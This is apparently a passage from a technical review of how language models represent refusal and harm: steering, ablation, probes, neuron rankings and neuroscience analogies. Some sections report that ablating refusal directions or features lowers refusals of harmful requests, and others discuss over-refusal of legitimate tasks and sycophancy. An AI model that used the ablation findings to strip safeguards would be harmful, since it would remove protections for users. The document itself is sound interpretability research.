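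That conclusion depends partly on how hard they steered. When a model refuses almost everything, directions with different effects can no longer be told apart. At the next lower strength they report for Gemma, the seven directions in the safety cluster still led to refusals of 96% to 100% of benign prompts. The other four led to refusals of 47% to 71%, even though all eleven vectors had the same length. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical rates are the high-strength limit of curves that differ at moderate strength. (The moderate-strength figures need some caution. At the weakest steering in the same table, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of benign prompts, well below the supposed starting point of 50%, so the test set may have been different.)

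The directions also differed in how they made a model refuse. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort 25 steered replies per direction into five types: refusals that cite safety or ethics, refusals that cite the model's own limits, replies that call the request unclear, refusals without a reason, and replies that do not refuse. The most common type for each direction was:

| Steering direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
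|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | model's limits, 100% | safety, 48% | safety, 64% |
| Unsupported | model's limits, 100% | unclear request, 40% | model's limits, 84% |
| Indeterminate | model's limits, 92% | safety, 48% | model's limits, 80% |
| Incomplete | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |
| The seven in the safety cluster | safety, 56–100% | safety, 68–92% | safety, 96–100% |

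The eleven directions look like one when the only labels for replies are refused and answered. With five labels, they fall into only three groups in Gemma and Qwen and two in Llama, with different members in each model.

Even the two-label count depends on what the automatic judge treats as a refusal. The judge, WildGuard, matched 96% of human labels on replies where three annotators were unanimous. On the remaining replies, it sometimes labeled a request for clarification as a refusal, such as when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked. With a judge like this, a direction that makes a model ask more questions will appear to make it refuse.

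Khindkar and Povarova tested the effect on wording more directly by keeping the decision to refuse nearly constant. They asked Gemma-2-9B-IT ten questions about its hidden instructions, most of which it already refuses or deflects, and added a direction computed from harmful requests. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words and phrases from a list that includes "dangerous", "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length produced rates of 1.13 to 2.16. In a smaller Gemma model, the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37.

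This is convincing evidence for these ten prompts. One reply with a rate of 13.6 raised the unsteered average to 2.55, while the median was only 1.02, so the typical reply changed even more than the average did. However, the word list also contains stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", and Khindkar and Povarova accept that part of the shift is toward formulaic refusals rather than talk of harm.

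They also steered the other way, adding a direction computed from questions about hidden instructions while the model answered harmful requests. Phrases such as "language model" and "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. This increase is about a third as large as the one in the first direction (2.5 against 7.8), though they describe it as an order of magnitude smaller, and it is larger as a multiple of the starting rate. The two word lists also differ in length and content, so the experiment is weak evidence of which direction has more influence on wording.

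The earlier similarity of 0.25 for these two categories is between the directions of two trained classifiers. Khindkar and Povarova steered with differences in means instead, so that figure does not describe the vectors in this experiment. The harm classifier's direction had a similarity of only 0.68 with the corresponding difference in means.

Son and colleagues compared safety refusals with refusals due to missing knowledge, and their results also suggest a common refusal component with a separate influence on the stated reason. They used the logit lens, a method that shows which words a direction makes more or less likely. In a Llama model, the component shared by the two refusal directions promoted "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions separated words like "presently" from "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". This difference became pronounced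 only in the last layers of the models. Son and colleagues infer that a model determines whether to refuse before it determines the reason. This order is plausible, but the method tracks when a component becomes visible, and a model could represent the reason earlier in another form.

### Shared features behind different directions

Two directions can differ while drawing on the same features. If one weights two perpendicular features 3 to 1 and another weights them 1 to 3, their cosine similarity is 0.6. Joad and colleagues think something like this happens with refusal. For each of the eleven categories, they ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000.

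Most features appeared in most lists, and the researchers call these a reusable core. A smaller group appeared in only a few lists, such as features associated with short "I don't understand" replies or legal disclaimers. Steering with just the top ten features for a category again raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, which fits a shared core. Random sets of ten features had a much weaker effect.

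The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that 893 features in a middle layer appear in all eleven lists, but by their own pairwise counts, the lists for CoCoNot safety and XSTest share only 767 features, so no more than 767 can appear in all eleven. Shorter lists would also make the overlap more informative. Each list has 1,000 features, while Khindkar and Povarova report that an average of about 91 are active at a time in a dictionary of the same size at that layer. Many of the listed features were therefore probably active about as often on refused prompts as on answered ones, and could match across lists for reasons unrelated to refusal.

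### What remains after ablation

Ablation suggests more separation between categories than steering does. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts per category, all of which it had refused before the change. It no longer refused any of the prompts about hate speech, crimes or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 45% of the humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported requests and 34% of the incomplete ones. The non-safety refusals evidently depend partly on the safety direction, since more than half of them disappeared when it was removed, and partly on something else.

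Llama and Qwen also kept many of their non-safety refusals. Their figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them from the start.

In a second test, Joad and colleagues removed each of the eleven category directions in turn and measured the effect on a common set of prompts. In Gemma, removing a single direction never eliminated more than 14% of refusals, and in most cases it eliminated less than 2%. Removing the WildGuardMix safety direction eliminated 1.8%, so the safety direction in the first test was presumably a different vector. Apparently, removing two directions that can both reasonably be labeled "safety" can have very different effects.

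In the main text, Joad and colleagues contrast these weak results with a direction computed from prompts in all eleven categories, which they report ended 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. They treat this as evidence of a shared refusal core. But those figures match appendix entries for directions built in other ways. For directions that mix all eleven categories, the appendix gives averages of only 35% to 46%, and the result for Qwen ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts were sampled. Mixed directions still did better than most single-category ones, but much less reliably than the main text suggests.

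Khindkar and Povarova removed groups of sparse autoencoder features instead of directions and found a cleaner separation. Removing features associated with harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about hidden instructions at 100%. Removing features associated with questions about hidden instructions lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing random features had no effect.

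These rates come from 20 prompts per category and a classifier that looks for refusal phrases. When a language model labeled the same replies in more detail, many that no longer counted as refusals were labeled deflections, in which Gemma changes the subject. By these labels, the share of questions about hidden instructions that Gemma neither refused nor deflected rose only from 0% to 10%. The features therefore seem to affect how Gemma avoids answering these questions more than whether it discloses anything.

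Researchers can also divide refusals by whether they are correct. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of legitimate tasks, such as translating a sentence that mentions a dangerous chemical. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions for these two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.41. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals less than correct ones. They conclude that refusals of harmful requests share one direction, while mistaken refusals have a different direction for each task.

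Maskey and colleagues may have found one direction for refusals of harmful requests and several for mistaken refusals partly because of how they divided the data. They computed directions for mistaken refusals separately for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, each with its own instructions and format. Their case for a universal harmful direction rests mainly on a single vector from pooled harmful requests. Since the number of directions depends on whether the data are pooled or split, a fair comparison would divide both kinds of refusal by task. Their probe for telling the two kinds apart was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, but they warn that it may have detected differences in the wording and source of the prompts.

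### Why the methods give different counts

Geometry, steering and ablation measure different properties of a direction, and they can give different results even in the simple model with one refusal score, *q*·*h*. Let *w* be a direction of length 1 whose cosine with *q* is *c*. Adding α*w* to an activation raises the score by α*c*. If the activation lies along *q*, removing *w* lowers the score by a fraction *c*². The cosine is squared because it determines both how much of *w* the activation contains and how much that part adds to the score.

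| Cosine with *q* | Steering strength needed, compared with *q* | Score left after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 19% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 75% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 91% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.5 therefore works as a steering vector, but ablating it does little. This may be why steering along Gemma's hate speech direction made the model refuse every test prompt, while ablating it ended only 0.4% of refusals. Backup mechanisms that take over when one component is missing would produce the same pattern. Joad and colleagues also used different procedures for the two tests, steering at one layer but ablating at all of them.

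The similarity between two directions predicts neither effect well. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes have a similarity of 0.92, or an angle of 23°, yet removing the crime direction ended 14% of Gemma's refusals. In the simple model, if one direction has a cosine of 0.5 with *q*, another at 23° from it can have a cosine anywhere from 0.12 to 0.80, so ablating it would leave anywhere from 99% to 36% of the score. Conversely, two perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.7 with *q* and steer equally well.

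Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument against counting directions by steering. For small changes, adding a steering vector *v* with strength α changes the model's outputs by approximately α*Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to changes in the activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀, then adding any multiple of *v*₀ to *v* leaves this effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors steer the model in the same way.

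The algebra does not depend on their experiments, which cover five traits, including formality and politeness, but not refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the results very little. They also compared two ways of computing the vector for each trait and found similar effects even when the two vectors pointed in very different directions, with a cosine of −0.54 in one case. That case is hard to accept as evidence of equivalence, because reversing a vector that increases a trait should decrease the trait. Perhaps neither vector had much effect at the strength they used.

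It also implies that a study's output labels limit how many directions steering can distinguish. If researchers score *m* outcomes, the relevant version of *J* has only *m* rows, so to first order there are at most *m* independent kinds of effect. Scoring each reply as refused or answered gives one row. Directions that change the refusal rate then differ only in the strength and sign of their effect. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, the test cannot detect changes along the other 3,583. The five reply types that Joad and colleagues used allow up to four independent effects, since their shares must add up to 100%.

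## Harm types: how the length of the list affects the structure found

Input categories limit how many dimensions of harm a study can find, just as output labels limit how many refusal directions a steering test can tell apart. A researcher who computes one direction for each of *k* harm types has *k* vectors, which span at most *k* dimensions. With seven harm types, the researcher can find at most seven dimensions, even if the model uses hundreds. A longer list raises this limit, but the number of dimensions researchers report also depends on how they count them.

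### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, used a list of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The list comes from CatQA, a dataset that divides harmful questions into 11 categories with five subcategories each. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe to tell ten harmful prompts from ten safe ones, and used the probe's weight vector as the direction for that kind of harm. They ran their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated most of them on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

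To count dimensions, they applied singular value decomposition to the 55 vectors. This method finds perpendicular components and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length each one accounts for. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, largest first, the effective rank is the smallest *K* for which

(σ₁² + … + σ*ₖ*²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ, where *k* = *K*

With the threshold τ at 95%, *K* was 1 in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. Qwen showed a similar pattern, but only at lower thresholds. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm directions span a low-rank subspace.

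The directions must have been very similar. If 55 vectors have equal lengths and equal pairwise similarities, one component holds 95% of the total only when those similarities are about 0.95.

Much of this agreement may come from the comparison set. All 55 probes used the same ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. When every harm type is compared with the same distant set of prompts, the differences in means look alike, and trained probes are fitted to the same contrast. Ten prompts are also a small sample, and anything peculiar to them affects all 55 probes in the same way.

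Other results also suggest that the probes learned something cruder than harm. Their accuracy averaged 90% on test data from the same source as their training data but 65% on other datasets. (With 20 prompts per probe, the researchers presumably split the data by token, so the test data probably included tokens from training prompts.) In a sentence about a chef sharpening his knives and other "cooking weapons", the word "weapons" scored 0.92 out of 1 for harm.

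Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so at least two directions can separate each kind of harm from the safe prompts. The new directions were also similar to one another, though less so than the originals. Their largest component held at least 84% but less than 95% of the total in every layer. An effective rank of 1 therefore means that the 55 probes had nearly the same direction, not that harm has only one dimension in the model.

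Their ablations add little evidence about the rank. The unmodified Llama gave safe replies to 89 of 100 harmful prompts, and it gave 91 whether they removed all 55 directions or only the dominant one. They interpret the match as support for a low rank, but two interventions that have almost no effect will give similar results whatever the rank. Steering against the dominant direction cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack on Llama from 94% to 50%. In Qwen, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

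### One geometry, two descriptions

Suppose that 55 directions have length 1 and each pair has a similarity of 0.5, as in the earlier model where each category has a shared part and an equally large specific part. The table of their dot products has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue, which equals σ₁², is 1 + 54 × 0.5 = 28, and the other 54 are all 0.5. The eigenvalues sum to 55, so the first component accounts for 28/55, or 51%, of the total. Reaching 90% (49.5 out of 55) takes that component and 43 of the others.

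The same calculation for shorter lists gives:

| Harm types on the list | Share of the largest component | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 5 | 60% | 4 |
| 11 | 55% | 9 |
| 55 | 51% | 44 |

The relationship between any two categories is the same in every row. But the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance is about four fifths of the number of categories, so a researcher who splits the list more finely will report more dimensions. With 55 categories, a researcher could accurately report either 44 dimensions or one dominant direction, since the largest component is 56 times the size of any other.

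In this example, the average direction lies exactly along the dominant component, so subtracting it removes that component and leaves 54 equal ones, each with 1.9% of the remaining variance. Principal component analysis normally includes this step, because variance means spread around an average. Shah and colleagues left it out, so their 95% is a share of squared length, and much of it reflects how far the average direction is from zero. Their method is a reasonable way to look for a shared part, but it provides very little information about whether the remaining differences between harm types have any structure.

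In a separate analysis of those differences, they grouped the 55 vectors with *k*-means, a clustering algorithm, and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 parent categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072. The probe for racial hate was apparently no closer to the one for religious intolerance than to the one for tax planning. Perhaps the model divides harm differently from CatQA. A simpler explanation is that ten prompts per subcategory are too few, so most of the differences between the probes were noise. Longer lists make this problem worse unless the researchers also collect more prompts.

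### What remains after removing general harm

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied those differences directly, using CatQA's 11 main categories. They paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and in a similar form, rather than using a common comparison set. For instance, they paired a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes. They collected 100 pairs per category and another 100 that mixed all the categories, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

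For each layer, they computed a difference in means *v*₍c₎ for each category *c* and a general harm direction *v*₍g₎ from the mixed pairs. They then subtracted the part of each category's direction that lies along the general one:

remainder = *v*₍c₎ − (*v*₍c₎·*u*) *u*, where *u* = *v*₍g₎/|*v*₍g₎|

In the earlier model, where *v*₍c₎ = *g* + *s*₍c₎, the remainder is *s*₍c₎ minus the average of all 11 specific parts, so the shared part *g* disappears. The 11 remainders add up to zero, so they span at most ten dimensions. If one category has twice as much of *g* as the others, only about 0.06 of *g* stays in that category's remainder.

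Park and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each remainder while the models processed up to 100 harmless instructions. In one experiment, they asked each model whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased "yes" answers the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five had little or no effect. The order of the categories by effect size was almost the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

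In another experiment, they counted how often steering made the model refuse. Rank correlations between models were lower here, at 0.59 to 0.80. The remainders that most raised judgments of harm also didn't always cause the most refusals. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time, while the illegal activity remainder raised them by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. The experiment used so few instructions that these rates amount to about one refusal and seven refusals. This fits the earlier finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harm directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent.

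Neither experiment included random directions as a control, which matters because the judgment test can be fragile. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a similar test in which steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction reversed 23% of its answers. When the researchers repeated the test at a matched strength, with a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none. The five remainders with little effect partly substitute for this control, because Park and colleagues gave all 11 remainders the same length within each model, and disruption alone would probably have affected those five categories too.

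However, because the lengths were equal, a remainder that is tiny in ordinary prompts received the same boost as a large one. The results therefore show what a remainder can do at a chosen strength, but not how much it normally contributes.

### How a perpendicular direction can raise the general signal

A direction with no general harm in it can still make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, probably in part because the model has to infer harm from specifics. The matched pair for adult content contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so its remainder should contain sexual content. Adding this remainder to a harmless instruction may make the model represent the instruction as a request for pornography, which later layers then classify as harmful.

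A two-number example is enough to show this. Let one layer represent general harm as *x* and sexual content as *y*, on perpendicular axes, and let the next layer compute

*x*′ = *x* + 0.5*y*  and  *y*′ = *y*

Adding 1 to *y* in the first layer leaves *x* unchanged there but raises *x*′ by 0.5 in the next layer. If the activation starts at zero, it becomes (0.5, 1) in the next layer. This has a cosine of 0.45 with the general harm axis, so the two directions are perpendicular only at the layer where the researcher intervened.

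Park and colleagues tested for this effect by adding a remainder at a single layer and measuring the cosine between the activations and the general harm direction at every later layer. This time they included a control, five random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm. Most remainders raised the later cosine more than the random directions did, and the effect was usually largest when they were added in the middle-to-later layers. The effect grew with steering strength and also appeared with a second set of 100 instructions.

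The cosine may rise because later layers infer harm from the remainder, or because the general harm direction itself changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so much of the added remainder carries over. If the general direction is closer to the remainder by layer 20, the cosine will rise even without any such inference. The five random directions do not rule this out, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. A direction that separates two harmless topics would have been a stricter control.

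### Reading the category from harmful prompts

The effects of these remainders suggest that models represent more about a harmful request than its harmfulness. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured that information directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in an appendix to *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a paper mainly about preserving refusals when a model chooses its words more randomly. They trained linear classifiers to predict which of ten harm categories a prompt belongs to from the activations at its last token. They used 10,583 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset for training and another 982 for testing.

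The classifiers' average AUC over the ten categories was 0.937, ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for identity hate. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.497. All the prompts were harmful, so the classifiers could not succeed by detecting harm in general or the style of a separate safe dataset. The categories overlapped, with about 1.5 labels per test prompt, so a classifier for harassment may also have used signs of hate.

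The shuffled labels show that the classifiers found a real relationship between activations and categories, but that relationship may consist largely of vocabulary, since prompts about drugs mention drugs. The average AUC was already 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 layers, and the later layers raised it by only 0.034. The classifiers were also never given harmless prompts, so nothing required them to distinguish drug crime from drugs as a subject.

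A classifier that learned the right distinction would still not show that the model uses it. A model must represent the subject of a request to answer it, so this information would be present even if the model refused every harmful request in the same way. To show use, researchers would have to remove the category information and find that something changes, such as which requests the model refuses or what reasons it gives. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separates how well a probe can decode harm from how strongly the activations support refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal seemed to depend on harm in two of four models, with causal evidence in only one of them. It depended on broader moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

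### Harm directions in an untrained model

If vocabulary is enough to separate harm types, a probe should work even on an untrained model. Maruyama and Pace tested this in an exploratory forum post on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints (snapshots from throughout its training). At each of 39 checkpoints, including one from before training began, they computed a difference in means for seven harm categories from the BeaverTails dataset and for a pooled category. They always subtracted the mean for the same set of Alpaca prompts.

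Every direction had an AUC of about 0.9 or higher from the start, when the model had random weights and had learned nothing about harm. Even random weights give different words different activations. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different words, the AUC at early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 for several categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The researchers first took this as a sign that the model might learn those two categories more easily. A later version, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, corrects this, noting that a high AUC in an untrained model cannot reflect learned structure, so some other cue must have survived the rewriting.

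The best-controlled test changed only the harmful content of the prompts and kept the sentence structure the same. On these prompts, the AUC was about 0.5 to 0.7 before training and rose more steadily as training progressed. When the harmless versions were also phrased differently, the AUC was again high at early checkpoints.

The similarities between directions appeared early as well. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight cluster at every checkpoint, while privacy stood apart, and the directions never merged into one. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model has a shared harm component alongside lasting category-specific structure. But a rough version of this pattern existed before training, when it could only reflect the prompts, and the shared Alpaca set contributes to the similarities at every checkpoint. The changes during training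 are better evidence that the model learned something. For example, privacy and hate speech shifted toward general harm when the developers began training the model to follow instructions.

Their steering results show that a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without controlling what the model does. The researchers took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the finished chat model, which refused about 32% of the test prompts without steering. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusals. Those from about 100,000 training steps onward had modest effects, and those from after instruction training could push refusals close to 100%. Yet even the direction from the untrained model separated harmful from harmless prompts in later checkpoints with a high AUC.

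They also repeated the shuffled-label test 20 times. The AUC averaged 0.51, but individual runs at later checkpoints varied widely. Shuffling rarely divides harmful prompts exactly evenly between the two groups. If one group has 52% and the other 48%, their difference in means includes 4% of the true harm direction, which can be enough to separate the classes well once the activations form tight clusters. The AUC can then be far above or far below 0.5, depending on which group received more harmful prompts. One shuffled run, or an average over several categories, can hide this variation.

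### Shared harm, specific harms or both

The longest list led to the lowest count of dimensions, so the length of the list was not what limited the findings. The comparison sets and the treatment of the shared part mattered more:

| Study | Harm types | Comparison set | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 55 | the same ten safe prompts | favors a shared direction |
| Park and colleagues | 11 | matched harmless prompts | isolates the specific parts after removing the general one |
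| Howard and colleagues | 10 | other harmful prompts | cancels whatever all harmful prompts share |
| Maruyama and Pace | 7 | the same Alpaca prompts | adds a shared part but leaves differences visible |

The best evidence that harm types share something inside the model comes from experiments that remove weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified weights that help a model produce one type of harmful content, such as malware, and set them to zero. This also greatly reduced other types, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though they had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories. A common set of safe prompts could not easily produce that transfer. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, so the shared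 weights help produce harmful text but are probably not the source of the general signal that probes detect.

There is strong evidence that models contain category-specific information about harm, but weaker evidence that they use it to classify content as harmful or to refuse requests. Park and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of use, which is clearest for two of their 11 categories, adult content and hate. Models probably have both a shared harm signal and category-specific information, but none of these studies establishes how much each contributes when a model handles an ordinary request.

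## Neurons that appear to serve a single category

The choice of categories affects findings about single components as much as findings about shared harm directions. A computer chip is a useful test case because engineers already know what its parts do. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

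| Effect of disabling the transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| Only some games start | 385 | 11% |

Disabling some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains a few "Donkey Kong transistors", although that is how such experiments are usually interpreted. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain instruction to start, the transistors behind that instruction will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that needs it.

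Jonas and Kording expect that simpler behaviors, such as a program repeating one mathematical operation at every step, would give more meaningful results. A whole game is a poor category because it combines many functions. They note that neuroscientists have the same problem, since behaviors that use only one brain function are very hard to find. Refusing a request is probably no simpler, because a model has to read the request, assess it and phrase a reply.

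### How the list affects the number of specialists

Let *R* be the set of all the categories a unit responds to, including ones nobody has thought of. The unit is a specialist for category A if A is the only category on the list *L* that it responds to:

*R* ∩ *L* = {A}

A unit is a specialist for category A if A is the only category on the list that it responds to. If a category B is added to the list and the unit also responds to B, it is no longer a specialist. Adding B can't create new specialists for the existing categories, because a unit that responded to several of them still does. The only new specialists are for B, and they are units that responded to nothing on the old list.

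This holds only if the threshold for a response stays fixed. If researchers count a response whenever a unit exceeds its own average over the list, adding a category changes that average, so the unit can gain or lose responses to the old categories.

Merging categories has the opposite effect, because a unit that responds to both A and B becomes a specialist for the combined category. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (Pessoa, 2014) describes a region of the left temporal lobe that responds to written words, the structure of animals and several other things. Price and Friston suggested that the region has a single, more abstract function, sensorimotor integration. Pessoa notes that such a label is useful only if it is fairly specific, since a label as broad as "cognitive function" would make every region a specialist.

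Some units will look like specialists by chance. If each unit responds to each of *k* categories independently with probability *p*, the share that responds to exactly one is

*k* *p* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

With *p* = 0.2, the results are:

| Categories on the list | Units that look like specialists | Specialists for one given category | Specialists among units that respond to anything |
|---|---|---|---|
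| 3 | 38% | 13% | 79% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.03% | 1% |

With three categories, almost 80% of the responsive units look specialized even though the responses are random. The share of all units that respond to exactly one category peaks at 41% with four or five categories, so lengthening a very short list can raise it slightly. But the share that responds only to a given category falls with each category added.

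A long list of categories offers less protection against false specialists when the threshold for a response is strict. If units respond to only 5% of categories on average, the share that would appear to serve a single category by chance is 14% with three categories, 32% with ten and 34% with thirty. Since no list length is safe, researchers would do better to calculate the chance rate from the response rates in their own data.

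Real responses aren't independent. On the 6502, each game needed about half of the transistors on average. If those needs were independent, about three quarters of the transistors would have looked like specialists, meaning that disabling one would stop some games but not others. Only 11% did, presumably because the games mostly need the same general-purpose circuits.

### General safety and suicide in Qwen3-4B

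Neurons in a language model can also move up or down a ranking when the category changes. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons that influence refusal in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. They scored each neuron *n* by

*I*ₙ = *c*ₙ × Δ*a*ₙ

*c*ₙ measures how strongly the neuron's output favors words that typically begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. Δ*a*ₙ is the change in the neuron's activation when the researchers alter the prompt. They ranked 350,208 neurons by the size of the score and kept the top 50.

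Their general prompts covered weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking and violence. When they repeated the procedure with prompts about suicide, 33 of the top 50 neurons (66%) were the same, but the most important neuron for general safety ranked below 500th for suicide. Liu and colleagues call this partial modularity, where two categories share many components but each also relies on some that matter little to the other. The lists would have almost nothing in common under full modularity, and would match as closely as two lists for the same category if there were no modularity.

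Liu and colleagues made that last comparison by splitting general prompts into random halves, which agreed on 47 of the top 50 neurons, or 94%. The drop to 66% suggests a real difference between general safety and suicide. Some of the drop may be noise, because smaller samples give less stable rankings, and the researchers report results for only 17 suicide prompts, while the halves seem to come from a set of 200 prompts.

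Some of the overlap is also built into the method. The factor *c*ₙ depends only on the model's weights and the chosen words, so it is the same for both sets of prompts, and neurons with a large *c*ₙ tend to rank higher in both. Replacing the word that represented refusal left an overlap of only 30%, so the choice of word affected the list more than the change from general harm to suicide did. Liu and colleagues consider this expected, because a different word defines a different behavior to explain. That is reasonable, but it makes "the safety neurons" a misleading name for any one of these lists.

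Disabling the 50 general-safety neurons mostly changed how the model declined. On 520 harmful prompts, the most common change was from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how a refusal is worded, not whether the model refuses. In a smaller test with only two labels, however, they counted most of the refusals as turning into compliance. The most likely explanation is that the two-label test counted warnings as compliance. If so, the same intervention looks either nearly harmless or very effective depending on the output categories.

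The intervention also changed 7 of the 17 replies to suicide prompts from unclear to a refusal. Liu and colleagues call this an improvement, although a blunter refusal may not be better for someone in distress. They attribute the change to removing neurons that soften the wording while leaving the suicide-specific ones intact. This is plausible, but the intervention also disabled the 33 neurons that both lists share. Disabling only the 17 neurons unique to the suicide list would test more directly whether they serve that category.

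Ranking neurons by their score for a behavior always produces a top 50, whether or not those neurons affect that behavior. Liu and colleagues applied their method to eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B, including arithmetic, factual recall and writing code. They found high-scoring neurons for all eight, but disabling the neurons had an effect only for safety and sycophancy.

Even neurons with a strong effect can have a misleading label. Liu and colleagues had a user challenge correct answers that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, had given to 30 questions. The model gave in on 36.7% of them, and disabling a small group of sycophancy neurons reduced this to zero. On 200 other prompts, which began with a false claim from the user, the model corrected 51.5% of the claims, and disabling neurons from the same ranking reduced this to zero as well. A researcher who tested only one of these behaviors might call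 them sycophancy neurons or honesty neurons, depending on which one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever was said before, which would explain both results.

### Areas for faces, places and food

Neuroscientists have debated such specialization for much longer, particularly in the part of the visual cortex that recognizes objects. According to the McGovern Institute's *these neurons have food on the brain* (2022), Nancy Kanwisher discovered face-selective regions there more than 20 years earlier. She and others later found regions for places, bodies and words. Researchers usually scan people's brains while showing them pictures of, say, faces and objects, then look for areas that respond more strongly to faces.

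*The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* ranks the discovery of category-selective patches among the most robust results in visual neuroscience. Critics such as Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, agree that the effects are consistent across people and survive many changes in experimental design. The dispute is about whether "face area" is a good description of what such a region does.

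Most of these regions were found by scientists who set out to look for them, which Kanwisher herself considers a limitation. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, therefore analyzed brain responses without specifying any categories. Their data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They arranged the responses in a table with a row for each image and a column for each voxel (a small block of brain tissue), and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

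responses (images × voxels) ≈ profiles (images × components) × weights (components × voxels)

All the entries in the smaller tables are zero or positive. Each component has a profile, which gives its response to every image, and a set of weights, which gives its strength in every voxel. Although the calculation doesn't use the images' labels, some of the components in this and similar studies appeared to match known selectivities, such as selectivity for faces. This is good evidence that those categories are not just a product of the standard comparisons.

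Another component responded strongly to food, which few researchers had thought to look for. Two other studies of the same dataset also reported selectivity for food. Because people often appear in pictures of food, one of them, *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, also tested images of food alone and found the same pattern. Excluding images with human faces and bodies left the two main components essentially unchanged.

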